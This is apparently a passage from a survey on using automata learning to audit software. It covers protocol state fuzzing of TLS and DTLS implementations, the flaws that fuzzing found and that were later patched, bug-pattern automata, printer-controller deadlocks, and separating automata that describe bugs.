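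De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, learned automata from nine implementations. For most servers, the alphabet had eight symbols, each for a message a client can send: ClientHello, an empty certificate, ClientKeyExchange, ChangeCipherSpec, Finished, application data, empty application data and a heartbeat request (which keeps a connection open). A test harness translated each symbol into a network message and the server's reply back into a symbol. Each learned automaton was a Mealy machine, with the server's reply written on each arrow.

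The learning algorithm was a version of L*. For each query, it reset the server, sent a sequence of messages and recorded the replies. De Ruiter and Poll had no direct way to check whether a proposed automaton was correct, so they tested each one with a systematic set of sequences. These tests expose any difference between the automaton and the server if the server has at most two more states. They also skipped sequences that continued after the server had closed the connection. For one server, this reduced the number of test sequences from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

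The server automata had 6 to 16 states and took between six minutes and a little over eight hours to learn. No two implementations had the same automaton. De Ruiter and Poll read the diagrams by hand, looking first for unexpected paths to a successful exchange of data, then for unnecessary states and strange replies. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the library that comes with Java.

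### One flaw traced through its diagram

The Java server's automaton had nine states. Two paths led to the exchange of data, where there should have been only one. The paths differed in a single message, ChangeCipherSpec, which the client sends to announce that it will encrypt everything from then on.

| Step | Client, regular path | Client, second path | Server's reply on both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
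| 1 | ClientHello | ClientHello | ServerHello, certificate, ServerHelloDone |
| 2 | ClientKeyExchange | ClientKeyExchange | None |
| 3 | ChangeCipherSpec | Nothing | None |
| 4 | Finished, encrypted | Finished, unencrypted | ChangeCipherSpec, then Finished, encrypted |
| 5 | Data, encrypted | Data, unencrypted | Data, encrypted |

After step 2, the arrow for Finished should lead to an error. In the Java server, it led to a state in which the server encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client. The applications at both ends would treat the connection as secure, while anyone intercepting the traffic could read and alter what the client sent. An attacker could exploit this by, for example, getting a tampered library into the client. The Java client had a related flaw that was worse because it let an attacker bypass the check of the server's identity.

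Oracle released a fix for Java in January 2015. De Ruiter and Poll learned an automaton from the new version and confirmed that the flaw was gone. Another team had independently found the same flaw by testing programs against a state machine they had drawn up by hand.

The diagrams of GnuTLS and OpenSSL revealed odd behavior, but finding the cause took further inspection. In GnuTLS, a heartbeat request during the handshake led to a "shadow" copy of the remaining states. The code showed that the request emptied a buffer the server needed to check that nobody had altered the handshake. The repaired version had 7 states instead of 12. In OpenSSL, an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made the server answer every message with an alert that usually indicates wrong keys. Closer inspection showed that the server had started using the same keys in both directions.

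Some audits found no new vulnerabilities, including earlier work that De Ruiter and Poll mention on bank cards, electronic passports and a handheld reader for online banking. The automata learned from the handheld reader did confirm a known attack and showed that a newer version had fixed it. *Black-box security analysis of state machine implementations* (de Ruiter, 2019) describes the Lego robot that the researchers built to press the reader's buttons, as the protocol required. De Ruiter also reports learning automata from 145 versions of OpenSSL and its offshoot LibreSSL. There were only 15 different server automata for OpenSSL and 2 for LibreSSL, and several known vulnerabilities were visible in the older automata.

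### Logging in with somebody else's certificate

DTLS is a variant of TLS for connections that can lose or reorder messages, such as video calls. In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (2020), Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues learned automata from thirteen DTLS servers and found four serious vulnerabilities. The automata averaged 25 states, compared with 9 for TLS.

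The worst vulnerability was again in Java's library. A server can require the client to prove its identity by sending a certificate, which is not secret, and a CertificateVerify message with a signature that only the certificate's owner can produce. The automaton had a path on which the client sent ClientKeyExchange, the certificate, ChangeCipherSpec and Finished, but no signature. The server accepted this handshake, so an attacker could log in as anyone whose certificate they had, and the application using the library could not detect this. Java's TLS library had the same fault, and Oracle patched it in January 2020.

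The automaton that revealed this was unfinished, because the learning algorithm was still finding new states after two days. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues made it readable with a script that removed every state from which a handshake could no longer succeed. The same script reduced the automaton for another server, PionDTLS, from 66 states to 11. An unfinished automaton is good enough for finding faults, since an auditor can try any suspicious path on the real server, but it can't show that the server has no such paths.

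As with GnuTLS, the researchers also used the diagrams to decide where to look in the code. While investigating a handshake without ChangeCipherSpec in PionDTLS's diagram, they found a more serious fault, that the server accepted unencrypted data at any time after the handshake. They also noticed that the programs with the largest automata tended to have the worst faults. When the developers of the Scandium server added proper checks on the order of messages, its largest automaton shrank from 45 states to 17, and all the faults reported for it disappeared.

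### A catalogue of faults written as automata

Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* that unwanted behaviour is not trivial to see in larger learned diagrams, although De Ruiter and Poll had called it "trivial to see" in a learned diagram. They wrote each known kind of fault as a bug pattern, a small automaton that accepts the sequences in which the fault occurs, and used a program to search for these patterns.

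The pattern for the Java login fault has three states. It stays in the first state until the client sends a certificate, then moves to the second. If the client then sends CertificateVerify, the pattern can no longer accept. If the server completes the handshake before that, the pattern moves to its accepting state, "bug". When a new handshake begins, the pattern returns to the first state, since it could otherwise raise a false alarm.

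To use a pattern, the program converts the learned Mealy machine into a DFA that reads both sides' messages in order. It then searches the product of this DFA and the pattern for accepted traces, as in any rule check. Each accepted trace is a possible witness, so the program sends the trace's client messages to the real server and checks whether the replies complete the pattern.

Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues first tried this on automata that people had read for the 2020 study. The program found all 22 faults the readers had reported and seven they had missed, including two of a kind they had noticed in a different server. These readers were specialists who had studied the diagrams closely, so an ordinary auditor would probably miss more. The comparison did not include the smaller TLS automata, so it doesn't show how much people overlook in a diagram of nine states.

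The program then checked 16 versions of DTLS client software against 16 patterns and found two vulnerabilities and 64 other faults. The largest automata had 387 states, and checking all the patterns took less than a minute for each client. Some of the faults in OpenSSL appeared only in a second handshake on the same connection, and only after a specific sequence of messages.

A pattern can flag behavior that isn't a fault. In tests of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the program reported that a server called Dropbear skipped a step. Dropbear's lead developer replied that this was intentional because the step made no difference. The program had correctly verified that the server broke the rule, but not that the rule mattered, which is a question of validation.

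An automaton can also be wrong about the software. After up to 24 hours of learning, the automata for the OpenSSL client contained two faults that did not appear in the program itself during a full day of testing. Both were gone from the automaton after two days of learning.

A catalogue can only contain faults that somebody has thought of, so Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues also wrote a general pattern that accepts any departure from the permitted order of messages. For one client, the general pattern took 26,965 tests and half a day to confirm seven faults, while the specific patterns confirmed the same seven with one test each, in less than 30 seconds. The general pattern doesn't show which requirement the software broke. The researchers recommend using it to discover new kinds of fault, then writing a specific pattern for each.

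### A printer controller with 3,410 states

The protocol automata were small, or became small after a script pruned them. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) learned a much larger automaton from a component that manages the engine of Océ printers and copiers. It has 3,410 states and 77 input symbols, so its transition table has 262,570 entries. Learning it took about 60 million queries.

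Hammerschmidt and colleagues report that people found deadlocks, in which the controller gets stuck, by looking at the diagram, although nobody could read such a table. Each dot in the diagram is a state, and the deadlocks are thinly connected strands that stick out at the bottom. Recognising them took knowledge of how the controller worked. The researchers also write that visual analysis helped reveal bugs the developers had not known about.

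The readers in this case found the deadlocks by noticing an unusual shape and knowing what it might mean, not by following individual arrows. A program could also have found them by searching for states from which the controller can never return to normal operation, but someone would first have had to think of running that search.

Smeenk and colleagues also built an automaton directly from the controller's software and showed that it was equivalent to the learned one. This check removes the usual doubt about whether a surrogate matches the system it stands for, but it requires access to the software and a way to translate that software into an automaton.

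An older version of a program can serve as the standard for checking a new one. Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager (2016) learned automata from an old control component at Philips and from its replacement, compared them with an equivalence check, and used the results to improve the replacement. This method doesn't require a written specification, and people need to examine only the traces on which the two versions differ. However, it doesn't reveal faults that both versions share.

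### Automata that describe a bug

An automaton that accepts exactly the failing tests shows testers which sequences of actions make a program fail, but it can be needlessly complicated. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description*, give the example of an online shop that crashes when a customer removes a certain product from the cart after adding it twice. An exact description must also track whether the customer has started a session and logged in, because a test without those steps isn't valid. The exact description takes 20 states, according to Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*.

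A separating automaton is simpler because it only has to accept every failing test and reject every passing one. It can either accept or reject sequences that are not valid tests. For the shop, Laumen and colleagues learned a much smaller automaton that describes the crash without the sessions and logins. Four states are enough to describe it: the product has not been added, has been added once, has been added twice, and has been removed after being added twice.

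Yaacov and colleagues tested the idea on 27 control programs for ASML's lithography machines, which print patterns on computer chips. The exact descriptions had 7 to 37 states, and the separating automata had 2 to 9, most often four. Their method uses RPNI for the last step, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest automaton. Laumen and colleagues use a solver that guarantees the smallest one, provided that every mistake in the learner's proposals is reported to it. For one program, they found an automaton with four states in 75 seconds, while the older method took over five hours to find one with nine.

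For another program, the newer method returned an automaton with six states and the older method returned one with four. Laumen and colleagues attribute such cases to the random tests that check each proposed automaton. These tests can miss a counterexample and let through an automaton that is too small, so a short description of a bug may be short because it is wrong. In three of Yaacov and colleagues' other experiments, the automaton had a single state. The testers' restrictions had left almost only failing tests, so an automaton that accepts everything was correct but useless.

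Another version of the method points to the cause of a failure instead of its first symptom. Suppose that adding and then removing a product causes a wrong error message that appears only at checkout. An automaton that describes the failures exactly accepts a test only after checkout. Yaacov and colleagues also let the automaton accept tests that have not yet failed but are bound to, so it can accept as soon as the customer removes the product, which is the step a developer should examine.

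An auditor of a classifier could use the same freedom to get a smaller automaton, by ignoring sessions that should never occur. This would be risky in security work. All the TLS flaws involved sequences that a normal client never sends, so an automaton that could treat those sequences arbitrarily would have hidden the flaws. There is also no evidence yet that the smaller descriptions improve practitioners' understanding, a question Yaacov and colleagues leave to future work.

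### Why these faults were recognisable

The readers of the protocol automata had several advantages. Each symbol was a message with a documented meaning. The diagrams had few states, or a script had removed most of their states. A specification stated the correct order of messages, and the readers could compare several programs that were supposed to follow it. The readers were also experts in the protocol and had usually designed the learning method themselves. Because these advantages nearly always occurred together, the cases can't show which of them an auditor could do without. The printer case suggests that a small diagram is not always necessary, at least for finding faults that affect the diagram's overall shape.

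Protocol auditors can also treat any unnecessary behaviour as a fault. De Ruiter and Poll argue that a security protocol should have none, whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it. This lets auditors look for faults without a complete list of rules.

The method misses faults that the alphabet can't express. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, depended on a false length inside a heartbeat request. The TLS alphabet had one symbol for such a request, and de Ruiter and Poll say their method would not have found the flaw. To keep the automata manageable, the DTLS harness in the 2020 study never reordered or split messages, so the study did not test the conditions that distinguish DTLS from TLS.

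Some behaviour also doesn't fit a small automaton. OpenSSL saved up heartbeat requests during the handshake and answered them afterwards. Describing this would take infinitely many states, so de Ruiter and Poll removed heartbeats from the input alphabet they used for OpenSSL. They also warn that their method would miss a backdoor that opens when someone sends a particular message 100 times, because counting that far takes many states and their tests looked only two states beyond those already found.

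### Classifiers learned from labelled traces

An automaton that describes a bug is a classifier, since it separates failing tests from passing ones. Running the software supplies as many labels as learning requires, but each label for a break-in or an illness depends on a person or on an event that nobody can repeat on demand.

Shvo and colleagues tested their malware classifiers on recorded datasets, as did Cao and colleagues with network attacks and Cho and colleagues with AI agent logs. None of them describes a case in which an organisation used the automaton, an auditor found a fault in it, and a decision changed as a result. Security companies and hospitals may have carried out such audits without publishing them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that audits fail. But without such reports, the practical value of auditing this kind of classifier is unproven.

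The closest case is probably Cao and colleagues' decision to leave port numbers out of their alphabet, but they made it after plotting the data, not after reading an automaton. People have also read automata learned from fixed, unlabelled recordings. Hammerschmidt and colleagues identified loops in an automaton of human driving as ways of following another car at short, medium and long distances. They also cite an automaton, learned from gene activity, that corresponds to the known cell cycle of yeast. Both automata agreed with what experts would expect, and neither reading exposed a fault.

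The catalogue of bug patterns should carry over well to labelled traces. If the automaton makes the decisions, every witness from the product is a real fault and needs no further tests to confirm it. Security teams could share patterns for common mistakes in intrusion detectors and check for all of them after each retraining.

An unexpected path in a TLS server is suspicious because a specification defines which paths should exist. In an intrusion detector, such a path is not necessarily a fault, since it might come from a wrong label or be a form of attack that nobody had noticed before. To find out which, an auditor has to go back to the training traces that used the path, and often to the people who labelled them.
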